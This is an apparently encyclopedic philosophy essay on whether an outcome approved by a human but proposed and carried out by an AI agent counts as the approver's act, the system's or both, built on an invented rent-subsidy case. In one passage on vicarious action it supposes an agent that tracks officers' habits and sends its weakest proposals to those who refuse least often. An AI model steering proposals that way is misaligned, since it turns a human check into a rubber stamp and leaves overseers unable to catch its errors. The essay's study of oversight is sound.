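# Human approval of AI-proposed actions: whose act is the result?

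## The question, an example and the terms it needs

Human approval of AI-proposed actions is an arrangement in which an artificial intelligence system proposes an action and carries it out only if a person approves. It is common with AI agents, which are programs that work through multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers design such agents to ask their users for approval as they go. Policymakers and companies now treat this kind of human oversight as a main safeguard against harm. When a person approves an action and the system carries it out, whose act is it? The question arises in the philosophy of action as well as in law and design.

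### An invented case

The following case is invented. A city housing office uses an AI agent to review rent subsidies. The agent compares each tenant's file with income records. When it finds income above the limit, it proposes ending the subsidy and gives a two-line summary of the reasons. Nothing happens until an officer presses "approve". The agent then stops the next payment and sends the tenant a letter.

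One proposal concerns a tenant whose income record shows wages well above the limit. The record is wrong because an employer reported another woman's wages under the tenant's number, and nothing in the tenant's file reveals the mistake.

Suppose the proposal goes to Ana. She reads the file, checks the income record, considers whether an exemption applies and approves. She has refused proposals before, and she would have refused this one if the record had shown a lower figure. Now suppose it goes to Ben instead, as the 212th of 300 proposals that afternoon. He approves it without opening the file, and he would have approved it if the summary had been blank. In both cases the tenant loses a subsidy she is entitled to.

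Ana and Ben are both approvers, people whose approval the agent needs before it can carry out its proposal. Ana gives a deliberated approval, meaning that she has weighed the merits of the proposal and could have refused it. Ben gives a rubber stamp, meaning that he would have approved the proposal whatever its merits. Many real approvals fall in between. An officer might read the summary but skip the file, for example. The two extremes are useful to compare because the proposal, the button and the resulting loss are the same in both. If the answer to "whose act?" differs between them, the difference has to come from how the approver reached the decision.

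### Doing it and being to blame for it

The answer to "Who ended the subsidy?" is an attribution of action, a claim that the outcome is something a given agent did. "Who is to blame?" is about responsibility, which here means being open to praise, blame or a demand for justification over an outcome, whether or not one did it. People easily confuse the two questions because they often ask who did something when they want somebody to blame.

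In the housing office, the questions of whose act it was and who is to blame can have different answers. It is natural to say that Ana ended the subsidy, but hard to blame her, because she did what a careful officer would do and relied on a bad record. She may still owe the tenant an explanation. It is less certain that Ben's approval made the result his act, because he did not know whose subsidy was at stake or why. But he is plainly open to criticism, because the office put him there to look and he did not. Opening the file would not have changed the outcome, which may reduce his blame for the loss, but he had no way of knowing that when he pressed the button. A manager who set the quota of 300 might also deserve blame without having approved anything.

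Causing a harm is also different from being responsible for it. In *Deviant Causation and the Law*, Bernstein (2018) imagines a fairground owner who lets the tracks of his rollercoaster rust. A child notices the rust, runs off to tell someone, trips and dies. The owner's negligence caused the death, but the law does not hold him responsible because nobody could have foreseen a death of that sort. So we cannot tell who ended the subsidy, or who should answer for ending it, just by listing the many causes of its end.

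### The causal theory of action

The usual starting point for explaining what makes something a person's act is the causal theory of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* describes it as possibly the most widespread and accepted theory of intentional action, though it has serious rivals. Buckareff's *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* gives its general form, which is that an agent's activity is an intentional action if and only if suitable mental states cause it in the right way and explain it. These states must make sense of the action from the agent's point of view. For Donald Davidson, the American philosopher who gave the theory its modern shape, they are a desire for some end and a belief that the action will serve it. Many later versions add an intention between these states and the movement.

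The word "cause" matters because people often have reasons they do not act on. In an example from the encyclopedia, Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut, and he also wants a bottle of cream soda, which he believes Gus could supply. Either desire would give him a reason to go, but only the desire for the haircut explains why he went. On Davidson's view, this is because only that desire caused the trip.

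Ben is in something like Larry's position. He may well believe that tenants above the income limit should lose their subsidies, and that belief would justify approving the proposal. But he pressed the button to get through the queue, and the belief played no part. Ana had the same belief and acted on it. The causal theory therefore lets us state fairly exactly how the two approvals differ, even though someone watching the two officers click would see no difference.

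The theory's defenders have had far more trouble with the phrase "in the right way". Davidson's example, now the standard one, is a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, one that leads from an intention or desire to the matching result, but too accidentally or indirectly for the result to be the agent's intentional act.

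Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* distinguishes causal chains by where they go wrong. The climber's chain goes wrong between his mind and his hand, so he performs no action. In another of Davidson's examples, a gunman shoots at a man and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death. This chain goes wrong after the gunman has acted. He shot at the man intentionally, but he did not intentionally bring about his death. Neither Ben's finger nor Ana's slipped, so if anything is deviant about the route from an approval to an outcome, it comes after the approver's own movement, as in the gunman's case.

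Some philosophers try to repair the theory by requiring that the agent's intention go on guiding the movement while it happens, or that the movement be sensitive to new information. The climber fails the second condition, because a sticky rope would have made no difference to how the climber let go. For more distant results, others require that events roughly follow the agent's plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution, and Keil defends Davidson's view that nobody can specify the right sort of route. Keil also points out that every course of events departs a little from what the agent expected, and that most such departures are compatible with the agent having acted intentionally. Ana's ignorance of how the payment system processes her yes therefore does not make the route deviant. But without a formula for "the right way", the theory settles only clear cases,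 and a half-read approval remains open to argument.

### When the chain runs through another agent

One kind of causal chain seems to fit the problem. The philosopher John Bishop, who defends the causal theory in *Natural Agency* (1989), coined the term "heteromesial" for chains that run "from intention to matching behavior through the intentional actions of a second agent" (quoted by Buckareff).

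The best-known example comes from Christopher Peacocke. A neurophysiologist reads directly from a patient's brain that the patient intends to make a movement, decides to bring the movement about, and stimulates the nerves that produce it. The patient's body moves as the patient intended, but most philosophers who discuss the case deny that the patient has acted. According to Buckareff, Bishop denies it because how the body moves is "wholly up to the neurophysiologist", even if the neurophysiologist has a policy of always matching the patient's intentions.

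Bishop thought that only some chains through another agent have this effect. Suppose an assistant merely holds together the wires that connect the patient's nerves. The assistant acts intentionally, and the patient's movement depends on it, yet the patient still moves her own arm. Bishop used feedback to tell the two cases apart. When a person moves, signals about the movement normally return to that person's brain and help to steer it. They still do when the assistant holds the wires, but in the other case they reach the neurophysiologist instead. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* raises the objection that the neurophysiologist could pass the signals on to the patient. Both brains would then receive them, and the patient would be no more in control than before. The verdicts on the two cases remain fairly firm, but there is still no general rule for distinguishing an agent who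 helps with an action from one who takes it over.

It is also an open question whether software can be the "second agent". Buckareff argues that a device can play that role without being an agent. His example is an implant that carries out a patient's intentions only when they align with those of the surgeon who designed it. The implant then puts the surgeon's intentions into effect by proxy. By contrast, a prosthesis that replaces damaged brain tissue, and so enables the patient to make decisions, does not undermine the patient's agency. The housing agent could resemble either device, depending on whose ends it serves when it acts on an officer's approval.

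A larger obstacle to using Bishop's idea here is that his cases concern the movement of a person's own body, and no other agent intervenes between Ben's intention to press the button and the movement of his finger. Another agent is involved only later, between the press and the lost subsidy. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* itself distinguishes cases like the neurophysiologist's from ordinary dealings between two people, where one person's completed action leads another to act. An approved outcome looks more like the ordinary dealings, and indirect control is normal for outcomes of that kind. For example, a woman who posts a letter has sent it even though she depends on the intentional acts of postal workers.

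Deviance can also occur downstream. In a case of Bernstein's, an assassin shoots at a victim and misses, and the noise wakes a rival assassin, who shoots the victim dead. The first assassin intended the death and his shot was necessary for it, but Bernstein holds that it should count only as an attempt. The chain seems deviant, though, because he never planned to wake anybody. If he had woken his rival on purpose, the death would still have depended on another agent, but it would not have been an accident. So the mere presence of another agent is weak evidence of deviance. Extending Bishop's verdict to approvals would require showing that the intermediary takes control of the outcome in something like the way the neurophysiologist takes control of the body.

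It is also unclear who the intermediary is, because an approval is part of two chains. One starts with the agent, which specifies an action; the proposal passes through the approver, and the subsidy ends. The other starts with the approver, whose decision the agent carries out. Both chains are present whether Ana or Ben is the approver.

The cases differ in what the approver does. Ana's judgement could have blocked the system's plan, which goes through only because she found the grounds good. That judgement also starts the chain of events that leads from her decision to the stopped payment. Ben resembles the assistant with the wires, because he lets through whatever the agent sends. His decision is about his queue, and the agent supplies every detail of the result (which tenant, which subsidy, on what grounds).

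The subsidy would have continued without Ben's approval, but it would also have continued without the proposal, so these facts don't decide between the chains. That takes a further test, such as which party has the last word. The chain that starts with the system is heteromesial in Bishop's strict sense only if the system has something that counts as an intention, or carries out someone else's intention by proxy.

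### One act under several descriptions

"Ending the subsidy" is only one description of the act. An act can have many descriptions, and the person who does it intends it under only some of them. Ferrero, in *Intention*, illustrates this with another of Davidson's examples. A man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. On Davidson's account, these are four descriptions of one action, which is intentional under "flipping the switch" and unintentional under "alerting the prowler".

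Ben's press is intentional under the descriptions "approving item 212" and "clearing the queue", but it is doubtful whether it is intentional under the description "ending her subsidy". Ana's press is also intentional under that last description. Neither press is intentional under the description "wrongly ending a subsidy".

The man did alert the prowler, though, as Ferrero stresses, because on Davidson's view an action can also be truly described by its effects. By the same reasoning, Ben ended the tenant's subsidy, but not intentionally. The example leaves open whether it matters that the housing system, unlike a light switch, may be an agent.

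Elizabeth Anscombe, whose work inspired the main rival to the causal theory, proposed finding the descriptions under which an action is intentional by asking the person "Why are you doing that?" If he sincerely replies that he was not aware he was doing it, the action is not intentional under that description. Ben could say this about ending this particular tenant's subsidy, but hardly about ending subsidies in general, since he knows what the button is for.

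He is closer to Ferrero's electrician, who turns on a light to test a circuit, foresees that the room will light up and does not care whether it does. Ferrero asks whether lighting the room is unintentional in the same way as alerting a prowler one doesn't know is there, and finds that Davidson's account does not explicitly address such cases. Much of the disagreement over rubber stamps depends on the answer to this question.

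### Approving, watching and four possible answers

Approval is one form of human oversight, which Mitchell and colleagues define as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. If Ben's job were to watch the agent and stop it if necessary, the subsidy would end unless he stepped in, and his inattention would be an omission. As an approver, he has to do something before the subsidy can end, which makes it easier to call the result his act. Arguments about approval therefore do not automatically apply to a supervisor with a stop button.

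Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue, or to rely on the absence of one, despite accessible evidence to the contrary. It often occurs together with rubber-stamping, but the two are different failings. Ben's approval is a rubber stamp but not a case of automation bias, because nothing in the file contradicted the proposal. If the file had held a payslip showing the tenant's true wages, and Ana had read it and still sided with the agent, she would have shown automation bias without rubber-stamping.

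There are four main answers to whose act the result is. It may be the approver's, because the system could do nothing until the approver, who was free to refuse, said yes. It may be the system's, because the system selected, specified and carried out the action, while the approver only allowed it. Perhaps the approver and the system did it together, each supplying a part that the other lacked. Or it may belong to the housing office, which set up the procedure and in whose name both the approver and the system work.

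## The view that the outcome is the approver's act

The simplest answer to "Who ended the subsidy?" is the officer who approved ending it. Four older arguments from philosophy and law support this answer, based on authorisation, the way we describe actions by their effects, the last voluntary act before an outcome, and guidance. All four work fairly well for Ana, but only some work for Ben.

### Authorisation

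The oldest of the four comes from Thomas Hobbes, in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651). When one person represents another, Hobbes calls the representative the "actor" and the person who owns the representative's words and actions the "author". Just as an owner of goods has a right to possess them, an author has a right to do an action, and Hobbes calls this right authority. An actor acts by authority when he has a commission or licence from the person whose right it is. If he then makes an agreement, it binds the author as firmly as if the author had made it in person, but only as far as the commission goes. Someone who falsely claims authority binds only himself.

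On this model, the housing agent is the actor and Ana is the author. Her approval licenses only ending this tenant's subsidy on the stated grounds. If the agent had also demanded last year's payments back, which the proposal did not mention, that demand would not have been hers.

Ben grants the same licence. Hobbes does not require authors to examine what they authorise. He allows people to give a representative authority "without stint", or without limit, and holds that they then own everything the representative does. He excludes people who lack the use of reason, such as children. A child can become the author of a guardian's act only by later gaining the use of reason and judging the act reasonable, which resembles what lawyers call ratification. Ben has the use of reason, though he did not exercise it on item 212.

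Hobbes adds that inanimate things, such as a church, a hospital or a bridge, cannot be authors. An overseer can act on a bridge's behalf, but his authority must come from the people who own or govern it. If software is inanimate in the same sense, ending the subsidy cannot be the housing agent's act, so it must be someone else's.

This supports the view that the act is the approver's but does not establish it. Hobbes was discussing things that people act for, but the housing agent acts for people. His remark rules out the agent as an author, but it does not show that the agent can be an actor or that the officer is the author. The right to end subsidies belongs to the housing office, which has given Ana and Ben the power to exercise it. So they may be actors themselves, with the office as their author.

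### The accordion effect

The philosopher Joel Feinberg coined the term "accordion effect" for the way we can stretch the description of an act to include its consequences, or squeeze it to leave them out. In Feinberg's example, Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies (Fockner 2013, *What is the accordion effect?*). We can say that Peter opened the door, that he startled Paul or that he killed Paul.

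We can describe an act by its consequence whether or not the person knew about that consequence, as with the man who alerted a prowler by flipping a switch. We can therefore describe Ben's pressing the button as ending a subsidy, just as we can Ana's.

Feinberg and Donald Davidson differ on whether the accordion effect stops when another agent intervenes, as the philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out in a comparison that Fockner discusses. Davidson holds that an agent causes whatever his actions cause, including effects that come about through somebody else. For Feinberg, the accordion effect requires a specific verb for causing the result, such as "kill" for causing a death. English has no such verb for causing an accident, so the accordion effect does not apply to a driver who causes one by running a stop light. Sometimes a suitable verb exists but does not fit because a second person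 is involved. For example, causing a man to move his finger is not the same as moving his finger.

Fockner thinks the two versions are compatible. Feinberg wanted to show that ordinary sentences about action contain hidden claims about causes, so he started with verbs like "kill" and worked backwards, while Davidson started with the act and worked forwards. But the example of the finger shows that some verbs do not allow an intermediary. Kirk Ludwig, an American philosopher of collective action, gives another example: you cannot butter your bread by having someone else butter it.

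Whether the accordion stops therefore depends partly on the verb. Ana did not write the letter to the tenant, even though her approval caused the agent to write it. But "ending a subsidy" differs from "buttering bread" because an official who signs an order ends a subsidy even if a clerk stops the payment. So Ana can have ended this subsidy whether or not the housing agent counts as a second agent.

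The larger difficulty is that Davidson's principle includes too many people. The employer who reported the wrong wages also did something that caused the tenant to lose her subsidy, and perhaps the manager who set Ben's quota did too. The accordion effect explains how a distant outcome can be part of what the approver did, but it does not show that the outcome is more the approver's act than theirs. To show that, we need a way of choosing among the causes.

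### The last voluntary act

According to *Causing Things and Doing Things*, a central question in *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, is how we single out "the cause" of an event from its many necessary conditions. Hart and Honoré give priority to voluntary human action. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) illustrate this with the example of someone who deliberately throws a lighted cigarette into a shrub, which catches fire. If the wind makes the fire worse, people tend to treat the person who threw the cigarette as the cause. If a second person pours petrol on the flames, people tend to treat the second person as the cause instead. In law, an intervention breaks the causal chain in this way when it is free, deliberate and informed.

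Ana's approval seems to meet all three conditions. Nobody forced her, she weighed the case, and she knew whose subsidy she was ending and why. The outcome therefore counts as her act, even though the employer's report and the agent's proposal led up to it. Nothing that happens afterwards changes this, because the agent only carries out what she approved.

The record Ana relied on was false, which complicates this view. If a nurse gives an injection without knowing that someone has poisoned it, we say the poisoner killed the patient, but the nurse still knowingly gave the injection. Similarly, Ana knew enough to have voluntarily ended the subsidy, though not enough to have voluntarily ended it wrongly.

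Ben's approval was free but not informed, because he did not know whose subsidy was at stake or on what grounds. He pressed the button on purpose, but he did not deliberate about the subsidy. By this test, his approval is more like the wind than the petrol, and we have to look further back for the cause. We may not find it in the agent's proposal either, because the proposal is a voluntary act only if software can act voluntarily. There may be no voluntary act anywhere in the chain that was aimed at this tenant's subsidy.

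Ben can make the outcome less his own by declining to read the file. This may seem odd, but he can still deserve more blame than Ana, even if his claim to be the one who ended the subsidy is weaker than hers.

Feinberg criticised Hart and Honoré's principle, and ordinary judgements do not follow it strictly. Cheung and colleagues gave 90 British participants a story in which one man instructs another to attack a woman, who dies of her injuries. The attacker's intervention was about as free, deliberate and informed as an intervention can be. But on a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the instigator's causal responsibility at 75.0 on average, and the attacker's at 89.9. In a second experiment, some participants read a version in which the woman survives the attack but later dies in a fall caused by her injured leg. Both men's ratings for causal responsibility were lower in this version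 and no longer differed significantly.

These results partly support and partly undercut the view that the act is the approver's. If the agent's execution of the decision counts as another agent's act, the approver may still keep a large share of responsibility for the outcome. But Ana's approval may not cancel the contribution of whoever or whatever made the proposal. The evidence is indirect because participants judged two men who had planned an attack together, and the researchers asked about responsibility rather than who had done the killing.

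### Guidance

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action because the person guides it while it happens, rather than because of the mental states that came before. His example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill, and who never touches the controls because he is happy with its speed and direction. Frankfurt says the car is still under the driver's guidance because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and is in a position to do so more or less effectively.

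This is a good way to defend Ana's claim to an outcome that the agent specified in full. Gravity supplies all of the car's motion, but the driver is still driving. Similarly, Ana changed nothing in the proposal, but the subsidy ended only because the proposal met her standards. She would have refused it if the record had shown a lower figure.

The comparison is not exact, because the car keeps rolling if the driver does nothing, whereas the subsidy stops only if the officer acts. The driver can also brake halfway down the hill, but Ana's guidance ends when she presses the button, unless the office lets its officers recall a decision before the next payment is due. She does not guide the execution, but this matters little as long as the agent does exactly what she approved.

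Ben was not ready to intervene in Frankfurt's sense. He was in a position to refuse, because the system gave him that option, but he was not prepared to use it, since he would have approved the proposal whatever its merits.

Ben was still guiding the clearing of his queue, since he would have pressed the button again if it had jammed, but he was not guiding the ending of the tenant's subsidy. Many real approvers will fall between him and Ana. For example, an officer might skim the summaries, ready to stop at a missing name or an absurd sum but not at any other error. Philosophers call this sort of sensitivity reasons-responsiveness.

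### Acting through a proxy

Neither Frankfurt's argument nor Hart and Honoré's test covers Ben. To show that the outcome is his act, a defender of the view has to rely on authorisation, and so has to explain how permitting another party's act can make it one's own. Ludwig (2017) offers such an explanation in *Proxy Agency*. He uses the term "proxy agency" for cases in which what one person or group does counts as another's having done something. His main example is a spokesperson who makes an announcement for a group, such as a company.

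His account starts with status functions, which a thing can perform only because the people involved accept that it has them. For example, a piece of paper can serve as a 20-dollar bill only because people treat it as one. A status role is a status function that belongs to an agent, such as a judge or a police officer. The agent has to accept the role and fulfil it by acting intentionally.

Next, the company authorises someone as its spokesperson and, in the simplest case, gives her a message to deliver. The audience must also know about this arrangement, or it would think she was speaking for herself. When she delivers the message as spokesperson, her words count as the company's announcement because the company and the audience both accept that this is how the company commits itself.

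Ludwig takes "counts as" literally here and compares the arrangement to chess. When two people play chess, their following the rules is part of playing, not merely a cause of the game. In the same way, authorising the spokesperson is part of the company's making an announcement. The company's members are therefore agents of the announcement, and the spokesperson takes only the last step.

On this view, the approver in the housing office does more than let something happen. If a software fault stopped the tenant's payment, she would miss some money, but nobody would have decided to end her subsidy. An officer's approval is part of what it means for the office to end a subsidy. This is as true of Ben's approval as of Ana's.

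Ludwig's account also allows for a difference between Ana and Ben. Suppose an investor gives a proxy power of attorney to manage his investments. When the proxy buys shares, the investor counts as having bought them. He intentionally manages his investments through the proxy, but he does not intentionally buy those particular shares. Ana is like a company that gives its spokesperson an exact message, because she intended the specific result. Ben is more like the investor. He ended this tenant's subsidy, but what he did intentionally was let the agent's proposal take effect.

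Ben's position is weaker than the investor's in one respect. The investor chose his proxy and meant to hand over his judgement. Ben did not choose the housing agent, and the office employs him to use his own judgement.

### What principals and proxies answer for

In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) builds on Ludwig's work and asks who answers for the harm when a proxy's action goes wrong. He divides a proxy action into two events, the principal's authorisation and the proxy's execution. The authorisation gives the proxy a limited power to act for the principal. The principal is the author of the action if the proxy stays within that power, and otherwise the proxy is.

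A principal cannot hand over a power it does not have. For example, someone who does not own a house cannot authorise its sale. According to Garcia-Godinez, a person who orders a killing does not kill by proxy, because nobody can authorise a crime. This limit does not seem to exclude the housing case, even though the tenant was entitled to her subsidy. Officers have the power to decide cases, which plausibly includes the power to decide some of them wrongly. If it did not, no mistaken approval could be the approver's act.

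Garcia-Godinez then separates blame from the duty to compensate. The principal and the proxy share the blame because both took part intentionally. If an owner sells a defective house through an estate agent and both knew about the defect, or should have known, both are to blame. Either can escape blame with a valid excuse, such as ignorance that was not their fault. The duty to compensate depends on authorship. If the proxy stayed within its power, the principal owes compensation to the people harmed. If the proxy exceeded its power, it owes the principal compensation, though the principal may still be liable for poor supervision.

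If the officers are principals, Ana and Ben are in the same position on compensation, because the agent did what each had approved. Ana is less to blame than Ben, because she has a better excuse for her ignorance. In practice, the officers are unlikely to pay the compensation themselves. Garcia-Godinez allows proxies to authorise further proxies, so the office could be the principal at the top of the chain.

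### Can an AI system be a proxy?

An AI system may not qualify as a proxy on either account. Ludwig's proxy accepts its role and acts intentionally in it. Garcia-Godinez also requires an agent that accepts the role, and he denies that proxies are mere instruments. He argues that a dog cannot be its owner's proxy because nobody can authorise a dog to do anything. The owner may have to pay for damage the dog does, but that liability comes from owning the dog and does not make the dog's act the owner's. In an example involving AI, Garcia-Godinez treats the IT company hired to implement the technology as the proxy, not the technology itself.

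The housing office configured its agent, and the agent did not take on the job the way a spokesperson does. If this means the agent cannot be a proxy, it seems the approver can no longer use the argument from proxy agency.

Defenders of the view can reply that the agent is then a tool. When an officer ends a subsidy by signing a form, the act is the officer's, and the pen is only a tool. No second agent has a claim to the act, so the officer's claim is stronger than it would be with a proxy. The defenders can argue that the act is the approver's in either case, by authorisation if the system is an agent and by ordinary causation if it is not. Ludwig's theory also covers tools, because objects can have status functions too, as in his example of a royal seal. A letter from the housing agent can count as official in much the same way, without the agent having to accept anything.

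This is probably the strongest argument for the view, but it is not conclusive. A tool has to be somebody's tool, and pressing "approve" does not establish whose it is. Ana plausibly uses the agent to find and close cases. Ben has no aim concerning the subsidies, so he may be less the user of a tool than another part of the office's procedure. The argument also assumes that a system must be either a proxy or a tool. Unlike a pen, the housing agent selects the tenant and states the grounds. Perhaps a system can do this without being able to accept a role, and so would not fit well into either category.

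### Counting as the approver's act by convention

The main objection to the view is that a convention can make an act count as mine even if I did not do it intentionally, or did nothing at all. Suppose the housing office introduced a rule that any proposal left unanswered for an hour counts as approved by the officer on duty. An officer could then count as having approved a dozen proposals while she was at lunch. Her name would be on the records, but she would not have ended anybody's subsidy. Perhaps Ben's name on item 212 means no more than hers would.

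Ludwig himself distinguishes acting in someone's name from being that person's proxy. A guardian appointed by a court to manage a child's assets buys and sells in the child's name, but we do not say that the child bought or sold anything.

The best reply is that Ben authorised something, whereas the child and the officer at lunch did not. He pressed the button intentionally, knowing that this would put the proposal into effect, whatever it was. Ludwig observes that people who join an organisation can accept its structure without knowing the details, just as they can accept a contract without reading the fine print. Signatures would be of little use if signatories could escape a clause by not reading it. So the convention gives effect to Ben's intentional approval of whatever the agent had proposed for item 212. Since this approval caused the tenant to lose her subsidy, it is also true that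 he ended it.

The reply does not show that Ben ended her subsidy intentionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agent in a typical human action pursues a goal, usually adopted after an overall assessment of his options, and is aware of pursuing it. Ana ended the subsidy in this way, but all Ben did in this way was clear his queue. The comparison with contracts is also limited, because a person who signs without reading is bound by the terms but does not thereby do what they provide for.

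How much the reply proves depends on what the approver knows about proposals he hasn't read. Ben at least knew that every item in his queue would end somebody's subsidy. Another approver's queue might mix payments, file deletions and emails to customers. If she approves an item unread, she knows only that something will happen, so there is much less that she can be said to have done intentionally.

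## The view that the outcome is the system's act

An officer who approves an item without reading it leaves every detail of the result to the system. This suggests that the housing agent ended the subsidy and the officer only let it happen.

### The argument from the origin of the plan

The argument starts with what the agent contributed. The housing office had a general policy of ending subsidies for tenants above the income limit. The agent applied this policy to one tenant, specified how to end her subsidy (by stopping her next payment and sending her a letter), chose the timing and supplied the reasons. Ben added nothing to the plan.

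Suppose Ben approves all 300 proposals in his queue. The tenants who lose their subsidies are then exactly the tenants on the agent's list, and if the agent had listed 300 other people, they would have lost theirs instead. One tenant lost her subsidy while her neighbour kept his because the agent proposed ending hers. Ben's approval explains only why nobody stopped the agent. It doesn't explain the difference between the two tenants, because he would have approved a proposal to end the neighbour's subsidy just as readily.

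The final step goes from what explains the outcome to whose act it is. A house fire needs oxygen, but we do not say that the oxygen burned the house down. Oxygen is present whether or not houses burn, so we treat it as a condition of the fire. Ben likewise approves whatever the agent proposes. On this view, his approval is therefore only a condition too, and ending the subsidy is the agent's act.

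This works less well for Ana. If she refuses 20 of the 300 proposals, the agent's list alone doesn't explain why a particular tenant loses a subsidy. We have to add that Ana found the grounds good. A high approval rate does not by itself show that an approver is like Ben, because Ana might approve all 300 proposals if they all looked sound to her.

Buckareff's account of causal processes supports treating the two officers differently, although he does not discuss approvals. He holds that what kind of process something is depends on which causal powers are active in it. For example, if someone gives a poisoned man an antidote, a poisoning becomes the neutralising of a poison. Both officers had the power to judge the proposal. Ana's power was active even though she said yes, whereas Ben's was inactive and the process ran as it would have without it.

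However, supplying the plan does not always make the result one's own act. When a man cooks whatever recipe his newspaper prints that day, the columnist has chosen the dish, the ingredients and the order of the steps. Her recipe explains why he is eating fish stew and not curry, but he is the one who made the stew.

The housing case is different because Ben does not carry out the action himself. The agent specifies the action, waits for his yes and then stops the payment. It is as if the columnist came to the man's house, got a nod from him and made the stew in his kitchen. We would say that she cooked it and he let her. So the argument depends on the agent having both proposed the plan and carried it out.

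### Acting for another's purposes

Even Ben's pressing of the button, which looks like his own contribution, might serve somebody else's purposes. Philosophers of action call it vicarious action when a person acts in response to a demand from another agent who knew the demand was likely to succeed. To describe and explain what she did, we may then need the other agent's purposes and reasons as well as her own.

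For example, a woman wants a removal van to get through, so she asks her neighbour to move his car. She does not mention the van, and he moves the car because she asked. The point of moving it was to let the van through, even though he did not know that. The woman also knew that he usually does as she asks, so it was no accident that her request had this effect.

The conditions do not clearly fit Ben, although he pressed the button because a prompt appeared, and the agent's plan explains what the press was for. A prompt that offers "approve" and "refuse" is a question, not a demand. The quota makes it more like a demand, since 300 items in an afternoon leave little time for any answer except yes, but Ben's manager set the quota, not the agent.

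The condition about knowledge raises a similar problem. The housing agent has no information about Ben's habits, so it does not know that he is likely to approve. It would come closer to meeting the condition if it recorded how each officer responded and sent its weakest proposals to those who refuse least often. The manager is more likely than the agent to know that Ben approves everything, so if Ben acts vicariously at all, he may be acting for the manager.

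Even if the fit were perfect, Ben would still be the one who pressed the button, just as the neighbour who moved his car still moved it himself. Story, in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, argues that there is often no sharp boundary between one agent and another, because people often carry out each other's intentions. If your plans and reasons steer what I do, some of what I do can be attributed to both of us. On this view, the housing agent would share in Ben's approval, but the approval would not be the agent's alone. The argument also assumes that the agent has intentions and reasons.

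### Whether the system is an agent

Developers' use of the name "AI agent" does not show that a program can act. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for being an intentional agent. It must have states that represent how things are (its beliefs), have states that represent how it would like things to be (its goals), and be able to act on its environment in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs. For example, a person meets these conditions when they want tea, believe there is some in the kitchen and go to get it.

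A much simpler thing can meet them too. Pettit, who developed this approach with List, gives the example of a robot that sets bottles upright. The bottles vary in size and shape and lie at different distances and in different directions, so the robot has to detect these differences and adjust how it moves, grasps and lifts. A machine that always made the same movement could set a bottle upright only if the bottle happened to be in the right place.

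The housing agent may well meet this standard. It represents the tenant as earning more than the limit, it has the goal of ending subsidies above the limit, and it takes steps that would serve this goal if the representation were true. The representation is false, but people also act on false beliefs. The answer depends on how well the agent copes with variation. It resembles the robot if it can read an unfamiliar payslip, add up wages from two employers and notice that a month is missing, but it is closer to a smoke alarm if it only compares two numbers and sends a standard letter.

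List relates these conditions to a test proposed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Something counts as an intentional agent if we can explain and predict its behaviour well by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. The solar system fails the test because physics explains its behaviour better. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) takes a similar approach to choice. He argues that we should consider whether we have good explanatory reasons to view the system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives, rather than look for a mysterious property or expect its algorithms to be random or unpredictable. This offers one way to decide whether a proposal could be a voluntary act in something like Hart and Honoré's sense. The case for choice would be stronger if the housing agent compared issuing a warning, reducing the subsidy and ending it before proposing one of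 them.

But passing Dennett's test may not be enough. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, points out that the test applies to a system regardless of what is inside it, whereas the causal theory requires an internal state, such as a desire, to cause the behaviour. A defender of the causal theory would ask whether anything inside the housing agent functions as a goal and produces the proposal. If talk of goals only helps observers predict what the program will do, the program has not acted in the sense that Ana has.

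Others treat agency as a matter of degree. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe it in terms of seven capacities that a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

- representing its environment, its own state and the behaviours open to it
- having goals and directing its resources towards them
- assigning expected values to the available behaviours
- selecting and starting behaviour on the basis of those values or other criteria
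- planning sequences of actions and monitoring itself
- learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened
- exercising the other six capacities without external control or intervention

Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that a sponge larva swimming towards light is an agent, as long as we keep its limits in mind. They say the same of a "smart" robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. List includes robotic floor cleaners among systems with limited capacities, and he thinks we might best view some of these systems as advanced tools. The disagreement may be partly about the word "agent", since nobody disputes what a vacuum cleaner does. But if even a larva or a vacuum cleaner counts as an agent, calling the housing agent an agent establishes less than it seems to.

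Requiring an officer's approval is meant to limit the system's autonomy, the last capacity on the list. With Ana it does, because she stops some proposals. With Ben, the system is almost as autonomous as it would be without the approval step. So the same software can be more or less autonomous in practice depending on the officer, as the argument from the origin of the plan would lead us to expect.

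A system may also be agent enough to do one thing but not another. A vacuum cleaner can clean a floor without anybody's authority, but ending a subsidy takes the authority of the housing office. On Ludwig's account of status roles, the housing agent cannot hold such authority unless it can accept a role. It may therefore be safer to say that the agent stopped the payments and sent the letter, and that these events counted as ending a subsidy because an officer had approved them. A defender of the view could reply that the tenant cares about the money, and the agent stopped the money. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the description of the act from ending a subsidy to stopping payments.

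### Agent enough to act, agent enough to blame

The outcome can be the system's act even if it makes no sense to blame a computer program, because something can act without being responsible for what it does. A dog can eat a roast, and a toddler can tip a vase off a table, though neither is to blame.

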